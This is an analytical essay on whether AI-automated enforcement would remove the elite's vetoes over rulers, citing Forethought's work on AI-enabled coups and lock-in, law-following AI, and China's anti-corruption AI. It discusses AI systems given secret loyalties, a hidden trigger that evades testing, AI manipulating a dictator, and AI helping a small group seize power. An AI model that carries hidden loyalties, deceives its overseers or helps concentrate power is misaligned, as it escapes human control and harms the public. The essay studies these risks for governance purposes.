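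A ruler's satisfaction with the status quo is probably the best explanation when a policy lasts for decades and changes soon after his death. Poor information can explain harmful delays, but that explanation becomes less convincing the longer the bad results are visible. If a ruler avoids reform because he fears the elite, he isn't really unchecked. The people who could remove him have a veto even if they never vote against the reform or refuse an order.

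## Would automated enforcement take away the elite's vetoes?

Soldiers, officials and colleagues can constrain a ruler because he needs their cooperation. If AI systems could do their work and obeyed only him, they could no longer stop him by refusing. Automated enforcement, which means using AI systems instead of soldiers, police and officials to carry out and enforce orders, might therefore produce the sole ruler who has so far existed mainly in the model.

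*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes two ways in which people inside a state overthrow its government. Sometimes essential supporters, such as the army, launch a coup or stand aside when they could have stopped one. At other times rebels win although the government's supporters oppose them throughout. The essay briefly argues that replacing the supporters with AI systems that share the regime's goal would rule out the first kind, since nobody would be left to change sides. The second would become implausible if the regime were far stronger than the population.

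Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) extends the argument to people who don't yet hold power. A leader has to win and keep a human army's loyalty, but developers could build an AI workforce to be *singularly loyal*, meaning it obeys one person or a small group. Someone with such a workforce could seize power with few human allies and then replace those allies with AI too.

Being needed by rulers has given people the power to refuse, and it has also helped them win the vote. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, Moritz von Knebel (2026) reviews research on why elites gave ordinary people the vote. Rulers needed mass armies, taxes to pay for them and, later, educated workers, and most European laws on universal suffrage date from around major wars. He doubts that fear of armed revolt was the main reason, because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. If he is right,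 people got much of their leverage from being useful to the state, and automation would remove that leverage even if they kept their guns.

All this depends on AI that doesn't exist yet. Forethought's coup report assumes systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and public administration, and can control robots that fully replace soldiers. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. It also assumes that someone has worked out how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals their owners intend, which nobody had done when the paper appeared. The paper argues that such a regime is feasible, not that it is likely.

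### Collecting the tax without collectors

Officials would lose their veto most directly. In the earlier example, the ruler wanted a tax rate of 80 but the collectors wouldn't go above 70. If software deducts the tax from bank accounts instead, the ruler can order 80 and get it. The core, which ran from 60 to 80, shrinks to the single point 80.

Automation would also help a ruler carry out orders that officials are willing to obey but lack the staff to enforce. Forethought notes in the coup report that governments often have too few people to use their legal powers fully. Cheap AI labour would let a ruler use all of them, for example by enforcing every minor regulation against his opponents.

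Fear of punishment makes some human officials refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *AI henchman* for a system that is loyal to its principal, the person it works for, but has no commitment to the law. Such a system would not fear prison, and its main reason to obey the law would be to keep its principal out of trouble.

They illustrate this with an American prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, causing the prisoner to lose his eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the law does not treat the system as a person, the state may have immunity, and the staff who withheld the medicine didn't know the note was false. There would then be no threat of a lawsuit, which might have stopped a human warden.

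Partial automation weakens the officials' veto without removing it. Suppose an order needs the cooperation of 100 people, each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The order then succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. If automation cuts the number of people to five, the order succeeds 77 per cent of the time. The ruler can also choose five people more carefully than a hundred. But those five will know he can't do without them, and may ask for a lot in return.

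The AI systems themselves might refuse an order, but a million copies of one system would probably all accept or all refuse it, so by the absorption rule they would count as one veto player at most. A ruler could also find out in advance which orders the systems would refuse, whereas he can't rehearse a massacre with his officers to see who would object. As Forethought points out in *AGI and Lock-in*, developers can test an AI system in many simulated situations, including ones designed to provoke bad behaviour.

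AI can weaken officials' vetoes without replacing the officials. Ten thousand officials can quietly ignore an order only while the ruler can't see what each of them is doing. A system that compares spending records with satellite images can reveal that a village never built the road it was paid to build. This monitoring requires much less advanced AI than a robot police force.

### Who commands the machines?

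Automation could make reform safer for a ruler who fears a coup. In the earlier example, the ruler left the tax rate alone because he would gain 30 units by raising it but lose an expected 40 through the added risk of a coup. If automated forces halve that added risk, his expected loss falls to 20, and the reform becomes worthwhile.

Von Knebel suggests that military AI could protect autocrats against coups, while Forethought's coup report warns that it would make coups more likely. Both claims can be true, because automated forces make a coup easier for whoever commands them and harder for everyone else. A ruler who commands them himself is safer, but one who leaves them to a general may be in more danger, because the general no longer has to persuade troops to follow him.

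The ruler might not need to automate the whole army. Forethought observes that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. An automated palace guard might therefore protect him from most plots, even if human soldiers still defended the borders. But it would also endanger him if somebody else gained control of it.

Forethought describes two ways someone could take control of a ruler's automated weapons. An AI company's chief executive could give the AI systems a *secret loyalty*, so that they appear to serve the state but obey the executive when it matters. Or someone with much better hacking tools than anyone else could take over many weapons at once, especially if the weapons share the same software. Either person would have more power than a veto player, who can only block the ruler's decisions, because someone who controls the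 ruler's weapons can replace him. Developers can already train AI systems to deceive their users, but in 2025 Forethought considered this deception basic and easy to discover. It expects secret loyalties to become much harder to detect if AI takes over AI development.

Automation doesn't take away a council's vote, but it could let a ruler ignore it. The members of Chile's junta could defend their vetoes over Pinochet's laws because each commanded an armed service or the police. If machines under Pinochet's sole control had done the work of all four forces, he could have ignored the other members' votes.

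If each commander had instead controlled his own automated service, the vetoes would probably have been stronger, because the commanders wouldn't have depended on troops who could desert. Pinochet and the others might have hesitated to dismiss Gustavo Leigh, the head of the air force, if its aircraft had responded only to his orders. A council loses its veto when its members lose the means to enforce it, and automation causes this only if command passes to the ruler.

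Forethought's proposed safeguards for democracies are meant to prevent this. One is that no individual should control enough military AI to stage a coup, so orders would need to pass through several officials or be approved by several senior ones. Another is that a military should use AI from more than one developer. Only the first creates new veto players in Tsebelis's sense. If two developers supply the machines and either set can carry out an order alone, the ruler can use whichever set obeys. The second still helps against secret loyalties, because one disloyal developer would control only part of the force.

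### Getting the elite to agree

Replacing officers and officials with automated systems is itself a change of policy, and the elite still has its vetoes when the ruler proposes it. Officers who expect to lose their power are therefore likely to block it.

Something like this seems to have happened in China on a small scale. In 2019, the journalist Stephen Chen reported in *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* on a system that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had developed with the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies. It searched more than 150 government databases for signs of corruption, such as an unusual rise in an official's savings or a relative's bid for a public contract. Since 2012 it had caught 8,721 government employees, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment.

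The trial covered only 30 counties and cities, many of them poor and remote, which made up about 1 per cent of the country's administrative area. One researcher told Chen that the aim was to avoid large-scale resistance among bureaucrats. Even so, several local governments in Hunan province switched the system off, and officials elsewhere questioned whether it could legally use sensitive data. A disciplinary official in Jiangxi said that nobody there had wanted to hand over the data, but that they usually did "with a bit of pressure".

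Most of this comes from unnamed sources, and the local governments did not reply to Chen's questions. One researcher thought officials were uncomfortable with the technology, but that doesn't prove they had something to hide. Zhang Yi, a disciplinary official in Hunan, confirmed on the record that his agency was one of the few still using the system and was under "enormous pressure". The report is therefore reasonable evidence that officials resisted the system, but weaker evidence of their reasons.

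Local resistance did not keep AI out of China's anti-corruption work for long. Stefanie Kam's 2025 commentary for Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive*, describes how inspectors in Heilongjiang province used DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to find subsidies still going to three dead people. In another case, she writes, the model took 72 hours to trace bribes through 20 shell companies, which would have taken three months by hand.

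The central government later published guidelines for using AI to look for bid-rigging in public tenders. The state planning commission and seven other agencies issued them after President Xi Jinping called for better tools against corruption, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. An AI system had already led investigators in Zhejiang province to Feng Jiang, an administrator of state assets who had taken bribes from bidders. A court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison.

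Neither account mentions the earlier system, so they don't show whether the local governments that switched it off ever had to accept it again. They suggest that local officials can delay their own monitoring more easily than they can prevent it, at least when the country's leader wants the monitoring. The officials in Hunan could obstruct a trial that researchers ran, but they had no veto over national policy.

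Generals are better placed to resist than county officials, though they might still give way. Forethought expects rivalry between states to push armies towards automation, and thinks a war or other emergency could lead governments to deploy systems without proper safeguards. Officers may also accept machines that replace somebody else. If a ruler automates the border troops first, then the police, and the palace guard last, each group may see the danger only when the others can no longer help it.

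### Engineers, suppliers and foreign governments

A ruler who had replaced his soldiers and officials with machines would still depend on the people who kept them running. Engineers could refuse to install an update, and operators could switch off a data centre. There would be few of these people, so they would be easy to watch, but they could also secretly sabotage a system by changing how it behaves.

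The engineers may not keep their veto. If AI systems learn to do AI research and maintenance, a ruler could replace the engineers too. Forethought expects this in AI companies, where senior executives might end up directing a workforce of AI systems with hardly any human staff. Until then, automation would move the power to refuse from many soldiers and clerks to a few engineers.

Chip suppliers could block a ruler only slowly. If a fifth of his chips fail each year and nobody will sell him new ones, he still has about half of them after three years, which may be enough to police the country. Similarly, a company that supplies the AI model can withhold new versions, but it may be unable to take back a model that the ruler already runs on his own computers.

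A ruler with automated enforcement in one country among many would still face pressure from foreign governments. *AGI and Lock-in* lists foreign intervention among the main reasons past regimes did not last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, when Germany lost the Second World War. Foreign pressure can also change a policy without conquest. Japan had almost entirely given up guns, but its government took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Forethought argues that such pressure would disappear in a highly unified world, such as one under a world government.

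A foreign government that threatens war makes some policies too risky for a ruler to keep or adopt, as the rioting market women did in Guinea. It is not strictly a veto player, because the ruler doesn't need its consent to change a law. If he imports his chips or his AI, the supplier's government may have something closer to a real veto, since it can forbid the sale.

### A machine that refuses

O'Keefe and colleagues propose *law-following AI*, meaning AI agents that are loyal to their principals within the law but refuse illegal orders. They argue that the law should place duties directly on AI agents, which are systems that can do the computer work of a human expert, and require developers to design them to obey the law.

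The proposal would recreate a safeguard that automation removes. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse, whereas AI henchmen would not refuse. An AI agent's refusal to arrest the members of a legislature would have the same effect as an honest police officer's refusal, and every copy of the agent would refuse too.

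The proposal builds on rules that already apply to people. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), agency law assumes that human agents must obey the law whatever their principals want, and remain answerable if they break it. The older idea of programming legal rules into computers required somebody to translate each rule into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current AI systems can read and reason about laws in ordinary language with some reliability.

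They don't rule out a simpler safeguard, forbidding governments to use AI agents at all, but they have doubts about it. Citizens would lose the benefits of faster administration, and a state without AI agents might be unable to supervise private companies' AI or keep up with foreign rivals. They prefer to bar agents from sensitive government posts unless developers can show that the agents reliably follow the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that governments should verify that agents follow the law even when instructed to break it.

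Law-following AI can preserve veto players whom the law already recognises, but it can't create any where the ruler is the only source of law. A ruler who can change any law by decree can get a law-following agent to obey an order by first making it legal. In Pinochet's Chile, by contrast, such agents would have refused to enforce a decree that lacked the junta's unanimous approval, so they would have protected the other commanders' votes even if those commanders had no troops.

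It would also not stop harmful orders that are legal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that existing laws may not cover actions that are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI does them at great speed or scale. For example, a police officer may lawfully watch one person in a public square, and the law may not forbid using a machine to watch everyone in every square. Many legal rules also depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to software.

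The agent would also have to choose sides in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court may each claim that the other is acting illegally. Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law but says it is unclear how they should interpret it in such cases. It describes a military system trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear instruction about which comes first. A leader could also use AI to write a legal argument good enough to persuade the system. Human officers face the same problem, but a leader who wants a coup has to convince many of them, and they may judge the argument differently.

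Most of this is still a research plan. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas but does not present them as a consensus. A dictator would have little reason to adopt such a system once he was secure. The safeguard seems most useful in countries where courts and legislatures can still insist on it before the government automates the police and army.

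### The adviser no one else can check

In the Spotmedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that dictators have reason to fear AI because dictatorships are much more vulnerable to an AI takeover than democracies are. An AI system would need to manipulate only one person in a dictatorship, whereas one that learned to manipulate the American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the press.

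Veto player theory supports the reasoning, though not the prediction. The more people have to agree to a policy, the more of them a manipulator has to fool. A ruler who removes the elite's vetoes also removes the people who might have noticed that something was wrong. According to *Will AI shape our political future?*, Deccan Herald's review of *Nexus*, Harari also thinks that a surveillance system strong enough to control a whole country could sometimes act against the autocrat's interests.

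It is unclear whether AI systems will have aims of their own that they would pursue in this way. But a ruler could become dependent on AI even if the systems have no such aims. If he relies on one system to track the price of bread, draft his orders and report how well they worked, an error in it could mislead him for years. A second system will help as a check only if it doesn't make the same mistakes. Von Knebel raises the opposite possibility, that AI could improve autocrats' decisions by helping them process information, which has long been one of their weaknesses. The same ruler might be better informed about most things and less likely to discover what he has wrong.

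An AI adviser of this kind influences policy by shaping what the ruler believes, without needing to refuse anything. The ruler's consent therefore remains necessary and sufficient, but somebody or something else largely determines what he consents to.

### How far has automation gone?

The systems in the Chinese cases report suspicious patterns to people. Zhang told Chen that humans always made the final decision, and the later guidelines for public tenders also treat the AI's findings as leads for investigators. Chen also reports that a system in Guizhou province tracked the location of every police officer. These tools help leaders see what their subordinates are doing, but the subordinates still do the work.

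Some governments have said they intend to go further. O'Keefe and colleagues cite an unnamed American official who said in February 2025 that the goal of the government's cost-cutting programme was "replacing the human workforce with machines", and note that Britain's prime minister wanted AI to take over some of the work of civil servants. Forethought wrote in 2025 that military AI systems followed instructions, while human operators remained responsible for obeying the law.

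Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that she wouldn't be very concerned about an extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its current level for good. She is worried about future systems, which she expects will let a few people carry out projects that used to need the cooperation of thousands, any of whom could say no. She described this change as unlike anything in the past.

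AI agents also might not obey anyone reliably. O'Keefe and colleagues described the agents of 2025 as brittle and unreliable in various ways. Forethought noted that year that it was hard to make AI systems keep to their rules when people deliberately tried to get round them.

These judgements are weak evidence about what a government could build in ten years. But an agent that people can trick into breaking its rules would be a poor substitute for a loyal soldier and a poor guardian of the law. AI would have to do what its designers intended to satisfy either the ruler who wants machines that never refuse him or the lawyers who want machines that refuse illegal orders.

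## Can a ruler who may change anything make a policy last?

A sole ruler can keep a policy for decades by continuing to want it, but making other people believe that it will last is much harder. Suppose a ruler wants farmers to plant orchards, which take years to bear fruit, and promises to take only 20 coins from every harvest worth 100. A farmer will plant if he expects to keep at least 70 coins. But once the trees are bearing, he will pick the fruit even if he keeps only 40, so the ruler can take 60. Farmers who foresee this won't plant, which leaves the ruler with no harvest to tax.

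Economists call this a commitment problem. The ruler wants revenue throughout, but the best way to raise it changes once the trees are planted. A sole ruler's policies can therefore be less stable than the ruler's values. Good intentions don't solve the problem, since a ruler who wanted the money for the poor would face the same temptation. Turning the promise into a law doesn't help either, because the ruler or a successor can repeal it at any time.

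North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe two ways a ruler can make promises credible. The ruler can build up a record of keeping them, or accept rules that make it impossible to break them. They write that they have very seldom seen the first work for long. In the orchard example, breaking the promise brings in 60 coins once, and then nobody plants again, while keeping it brings in 20 a year. Keeping it pays if the ruler expects to collect more than three harvests. A ruler who may lose the throne in a war next year will take the 60. A good record also protects lenders less when the ruler can find money elsewhere. For example, Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale.

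### The English Crown and its lenders

In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. When the year was up he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years. The Crown cut the rate to 8 per cent in 1624, and the lenders did not get their money back until 1628. By the 1630s nobody in London or abroad would lend to the Crown.

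North and Weingast argue that the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, made the Crown's promises believable. The king now needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament represented wealthy people, so a king who wanted to cheat his lenders needed permission from people like them. North and Weingast describe the change as an increase in the number of veto players.

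Vetoes protect whatever happens when nobody agrees on a change, so lenders also needed repayment to be the default. Parliament did this by assigning each long-term loan a new tax to pay the interest. If the interest had needed a new vote every year, the same vetoes could have blocked the payments.

Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or about 40 per cent of national income. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to 6 to 8 per cent by the end of the decade, and to 3 per cent in the 1730s.

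The main challenge to this account is that interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and instability, as Sussman and Yafeh (2006) found in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*. British rates also moved with Dutch ones, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. In an earlier paper, also called *Constitutions and Commitment*, they found that the extra interest lenders demanded for the risk of lending to Britain rose in the decades after 1688. Other critics argue that the most important reforms came gradually, before the revolution. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, answers that 1688 was a turning point, but because of a different set of constitutional reforms.

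The growth of the debt is better evidence for North and Weingast's argument than the fall in interest rates. Lenders who had once refused the Crown were now supplying sums it had never been able to raise. Even so, they may have been responding to the new taxes as much as to Parliament's veto. A ruler who accepts limits in the hope of profiting from them may also have to wait, since the king lost his freedom at once but cheap credit took a generation or more to arrive.

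### Deciding, and sticking to the decision

The political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins distinguish a state's *decisiveness*, its ability to change policy, from its *resoluteness*, its ability to stick to a policy. The usual view is that extra veto players make a state more resolute and less decisive, which would make a sole ruler as decisive as possible and not resolute at all.

MacIntyre (2001), in *Institutions and Investors*, compares four South-East Asian countries that the 1997 currency crisis hit early. When too many people can block a decision, he expects *rigidity*, where the government can't deliver even reforms it has promised. When one person decides, he expects *volatility*, where policy swings wildly from one position to another. He argues that both hurt investors, so the risk to them should be lowest somewhere in between.

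| Country | Power to block policy | Loss of investment, 1996–98 |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | most concentrated | by far the worst |
| Malaysia | concentrated | severe |
| Philippines | intermediate | mildest, though still dramatic |
| Thailand | widely dispersed | severe |

MacIntyre measured the loss by domestic investment, foreign capital flows and economic growth, which all gave a similar picture. The pattern fits his argument, but four countries would line up this way one time in four even if the losses had nothing to do with veto players. He accepts that so few cases cannot provide strong evidence. Indonesia is the most relevant case here. President Suharto could adopt almost any reform that investors wanted, but he could also abandon it, and investors left Indonesia in greater numbers than they left any of the other three countries.

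### Can a government have both?

In *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010) question whether a government must choose between keeping policies stable and being able to adapt them. They point out that Chile has more credible policies than Argentina and is also better at adjusting them. Across countries, they found no sign that those with more stable policies or more veto players adapt less well.

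Part of the disagreement is about the word "stable". Tommasi and colleagues call a policy stable if it changes only in response to changed circumstances. A ruler who raises the bread subsidy after every bad harvest has a stable policy in this sense, though not in Tsebelis's. Their definition is probably closer than his to what a farmer or investor cares about. Their data are weaker than their argument, because most of the ratings come from surveys of business people and experts, who may give a well-run country good marks for everything. But when they used figures on government spending instead, stability and adaptability still tended to go together.

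They also explain how extra veto players could help with both. Suppose several parties take turns in government and agree to spend each year's budget of 100 coins wherever the country needs it most. Whoever is in office could take the money instead, but the others would then stop cooperating. If keeping the agreement is worth 55 coins to each party, a party that governs alone will break it to get 100. Two veto players would have to share the 100, so at least one would get 50 or less and would refuse. Spending then keeps following the country's needs, even when the government changes.

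The example depends on the parties expecting to deal with one another for a long time. If they cared little about the future, keeping the agreement would be worth less to them, and two veto players might agree to break it and divide the money. A sole ruler with a very long reign should also care about the future, but would keep all the gains from cheating.

### Machines that obey a person, and machines that obey a text

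Automated enforcement could worsen the commitment problem or largely remove it, depending on how the machines are designed. If they carry out whatever the ruler currently wants, policy changes whenever the ruler's wishes do, and the ruler's promises are even less credible than a Stuart king's.

North and Weingast argue that the English settlement after 1688 held partly because Parliament had already removed two kings and could threaten to remove another. They add that England might have ended up more like France or Spain if the Crown had had a standing army. This is a little too simple, because it also matters whether the army is loyal. James II had an army in 1688, but several of its senior officers, including John Churchill, went over to William. An army of obedient machines would have stayed with James, and Parliament's threat to remove a king would not have been credible.

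Machines could instead enforce a fixed text and refuse any order that breaks it, even one from the ruler. If the text forbids taking more than 20 coins from a harvest, the machines will still collect only 20 when the ruler orders 60, so farmers who believe the limit will hold will plant their orchards.

In Tsebelis's terms, such machines are a new veto player. If the text fixes the tax at 20 and the ruler wants 60, the core, meaning the policies that the two veto players would not both agree to change, runs from 20 to 60. This veto player would also be unusual because it never retires and the ruler could not win its consent by offering it a ministry.

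As with law-following AI, this veto constrains the ruler only if the ruler can't rewrite the text alone, but if nobody can amend the text, the machines will preserve its mistakes too.

A ruler might also combine the two designs by binding the machines to a text on a few matters, such as taxes and debts, and having them follow orders on everything else. He could then make promises where he needs people to believe them and still be free to change other policies.

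### How would AI enforce a constitution?

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the fullest account of how AI could hold an institution to its original goals. William MacAskill condenses it into a few steps in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025). He imagines a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely, though he thinks a single country could use the same method at home.

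The builders first train an AI system to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. A stored mind has an advantage over a written document because it can answer questions about new situations. If the system had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the constitution's founders, we could ask it what they would have thought of a new technology, which we can't ask the people who wrote the Bible.

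They then give the system power. They could let it run the country, or they could build every military and police machine to obey the constitution and to consult the system when the constitution's meaning is unclear. The machines would also have to watch for anyone trying to build a force not loyal to the constitution.

Next, the builders store copies of the system in many places, so that no fire or earthquake can destroy them all. Comparing copies also corrects small errors. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of recording a particular digit wrongly, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001 per cent. This works only if the errors are independent, and a mistake in the original will be in every copy.

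The last step deals with systems that change as they learn. A machine that has policed a city for twenty years will have had many experiences that the original version never had, and its goals may have shifted. The institution can therefore reload the original and ask it to judge the working machine's actions. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

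A reloaded original would know nothing about the past twenty years, and whoever briefed it could influence its judgement. Finnveden and colleagues suggest waking several copies, telling each the facts in a different order, and letting them argue. If the copies still can't agree, a cautious institution could choose an option that is safe but not ideal and keep its systems away from the question in future. Finnveden and colleagues also suggest resetting working machines often and having less experienced machines supervise more experienced ones.

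They prefer one central interpreter to thousands of machines each applying its own reading of the constitution. Supervisors then need to check only that a machine intends to do what the interpreter would say, which is simpler than checking that it understands every clause. But an interpreter that goes wrong misleads every machine that relies on it, so they would use several interpreters and resolve their disagreements before any machine acts.

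A treaty could work similarly. Two countries that don't trust each other would agree on a text, and each would make sure all its military and police AI enforced it. Each would also need to verify that the other had done so. MacAskill thinks both might want such a treaty, even a temporary one, to avoid economic conflict or war.

### Why would a ruler agree to this?

The English example suggests that a ruler who can make binding promises may be able to do more than one who can't. After 1688 William III had less power over Parliament than his predecessors had claimed, but he could raise enough money to fight a major war against France. But North and Weingast stress that the Crown's opponents forced these limits on it, often violently.

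Full automation would also weaken this reason. The Crown needed other people's money, so it benefited from their trust. A ruler whose machines grow the food, build the weapons and do the work of soldiers and officials needs few lenders or investors and gains little by reassuring them.

Fear of a successor might be a stronger motive. In a second model by Tommasi and colleagues, three parties want different policies, and those in power can fix a policy so that nobody can change it in the next period. Fixing it would prevent them from responding to new circumstances but protect them if their rivals took over. They may do this when only two parties hold vetoes, but not when all three do, since each party will still be able to protect itself later.

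The model can be extended to a sole ruler. Suppose the three parties' ideal points are all 10 units apart, a party's loss is the square of its distance from the policy, and each party is equally likely to rule next. Two veto players would fix their policy if they expected new circumstances to move everyone's ideal point by less than about 4 units. A sole ruler would do so for shifts of up to about 8 units, because he has more to lose if someone else takes over. But a ruler who was certain to remain in power would never fix a policy, since he could keep choosing it.

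The people around the ruler may have their own reasons to insist on a text. Officers and ministers who still have vetoes could refuse to let machines replace them unless the machines protect their lives and property. A rival state might demand the same before it disarms. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with different values could design an AI system that represents a compromise between them and give it the power to enforce that compromise.

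Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant power might first make arrangements meant to last a few decades, then extend them as it became more confident about the technology and about what it wanted. Nobody would then have to accept permanent limits at the start.

### Who controls the hardware?

Suppose the ruler regrets the constitution and sends an engineer to load a different system into the machines. If the guards at the data centre obey the ruler, the constitution ends when the new system is loaded. Copies of the old system in other countries would survive, but they couldn't keep the constitution in force because they couldn't collect taxes or stop soldiers.

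To bind himself, the ruler would therefore also have to give up physical control. The machines that enforce the text could guard their own computers, weapons and factories, and turn away any engineer he sends. Or several people could share control, so that none of them could replace the software without the others' consent. This would bring back human veto players, though they would need to control only the computers, not a whole army or civil service.

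Governments face a milder form of this problem when they give an independent central bank control of interest rates. MacIntyre notes that such a bank is more credible where several veto players could stop the government from overruling it. Such banks are also rare in developing countries, partly because powerful executives are unwilling to constrain themselves. An AI-enforced constitution would probably be most credible in countries that already have other veto players to defend it.

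Others must also be able to verify that the ruler has given up control. He might hand over every data centre after telling his engineers to give the software a secret loyalty to him. If farmers or foreign governments can't rule this out, they will discount his promise even when he has been honest. He could also leave the enforcers alone and swap the stored original they use as their standard. Copies held by people who distrust one another would help, because anyone could compare the copies.

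### Which of these steps are still unsolved?

Engineers routinely copy systems and correct storage errors, but they can't yet reliably give an AI system a chosen goal. Finnveden and colleagues wrote in 2023 that people knew less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling other people. They expect that a dominant institution would need to solve only an easier version of the problem. Its AI enforcers would need only human-level ability, and could be slow and expensive, because the institution could ban the building of better ones. Two countries bound by a treaty might not have this advantage if a third were free to compete with them.

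A system's goal might also drift as it learned. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate such drift through resets, supervision and voting, but they admit they have no argument that rules out every possible source of it.

Testing alone can't settle the matter, because a system might behave badly only in situations that its testers can't create. For example, it could wait until it saw the factors of a number too large for anyone to factorise, which it would recognise at once but the testers couldn't produce. To rule this out, they would have to read the system's intentions from its internal workings. Finnveden and colleagues hoped that AI systems would eventually make this possible by working out whole neural networks in detail. When they wrote, a team at OpenAI had done so for a small part of one network, with a great deal of work.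 In 2025 MacAskill still described this ability as requiring future advances. The treaties he proposes depend on it, since each country must be able to check the other's machines.

Finnveden and colleagues say computer security is their main uncertainty about whether outsiders could overthrow a dominant institution, because a single attack might do worldwide damage where power is highly centralised.

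## Is a society locked in if one person could still change it?

If machines enforce a text that nobody can amend, the society is locked in by any definition. The case is harder if a ruler keeps command of the machines. He could abolish every law tomorrow, but if he never wants to and nobody can replace him, the laws will last as long as he does. Whether his society is locked in depends on whether lock-in means that change is impossible or only that it is very unlikely.

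### Unable or unwilling?

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes existential catastrophe as getting locked into a bad set of futures, such as extinction or a civilisation that survives in a terrible form and can't recover. He defines lock-in as key aspects of civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he spoke of humanity losing the potential ever to escape such a situation.

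Under this definition, whether a society with a sole ruler is locked in depends on whose abilities we consider. The ruler can change any policy, so nothing is locked in for him, but everyone else finds change almost impossible. Ord's concern is with humanity as a whole, and the dystopias in his book include worlds that a small group imposes on everyone else. Ord would therefore probably call some of these societies locked in, though this doesn't follow from the definition alone.

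In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid Ord's definition because it requires deciding which options each actor has. This is difficult when somebody has built an actor to dislike certain changes. Suppose a machine has enough weapons to overthrow a constitution but will never want to, because its only goal is to enforce it. It is unclear whether the machine "can" change the constitution, but we can still predict that the constitution will last.

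Their own definition is based on prediction. A feature of the future becomes locked in at a certain time if it was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Suppose two evenly matched generals are fighting over a country, and one wants a religious state and the other a secular one. A well-informed observer would give each outcome a 50 per cent chance. If one general wins and the observer now gives his kind of state a 95 per cent chance of lasting a million years, his victory locked it in, even though he hasn't yet passed a law.

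The observer in this definition knows far more than we do, as if they had watched millions of similar civilisations. We can therefore be unsure whether a society is locked in. For example, we might think there is an even chance that the winning general is the kind of person who never changes his mind.

*Value* lock-in happens when all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller range than before and are very unlikely to adopt others. Finnveden and colleagues use the term for periods of at least millions of years. If one person becomes the sole ruler, the range immediately shrinks to his values, but it remains uncertain whether he or his successors will adopt different ones.

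In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows. He objects to definitions that require change to be impossible, because they leave out rulers who could change their views, and society with them, but won't. He regards such rulers as a central case of lock-in. He also accepts that a global dictatorship might leave the future open, since the dictator could give up power or rethink his values.

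| The ruler | Is change almost impossible? (Ord) | Has the future become predictable? (Finnveden and colleagues) | Is it lock-in for MacAskill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| never ages and will almost certainly keep his values | not for him, but for everyone else | yes | yes, a central case |
| never ages and often changes his values | not for him, but for everyone else | no | probably not |
| will die and leave power to an unpredictable heir | not for him or the heir | no | probably not |
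| has bound his machines to a text nobody can amend | yes | yes | yes |

MacAskill uses Finnveden and colleagues' definition, so he reaches the same verdicts. He cares less about where lock-in begins, since he sees lock-in as a large amount of *path dependence*. Path dependence means that an event that could easily have gone differently has lasting effects. If a general's victory raised the chance of a religious state in the distant future from 50 to 60 per cent, the victory would hardly count as lock-in, but it would still matter.

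The definition based on prediction seems better for judging how long a sole ruler's values will last. But as Finnveden and colleagues admit, it doesn't distinguish a rash decision to fix society forever from the settled view of a thoughtful society that would still listen to a new argument. A ruler who has considered every objection may be as predictable as one who refuses to hear any. To tell them apart, we also have to ask what could still change, as Ord does.

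### Stable against everyone but one person

Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution can be stable against some threats and not others. Certain people might be able to change its values while nothing else could. A regime whose ruler had fully automated enforcement would be in this position if no foreign power could defeat it. Its policy would then change only if the ruler changed his mind or somebody succeeded him.

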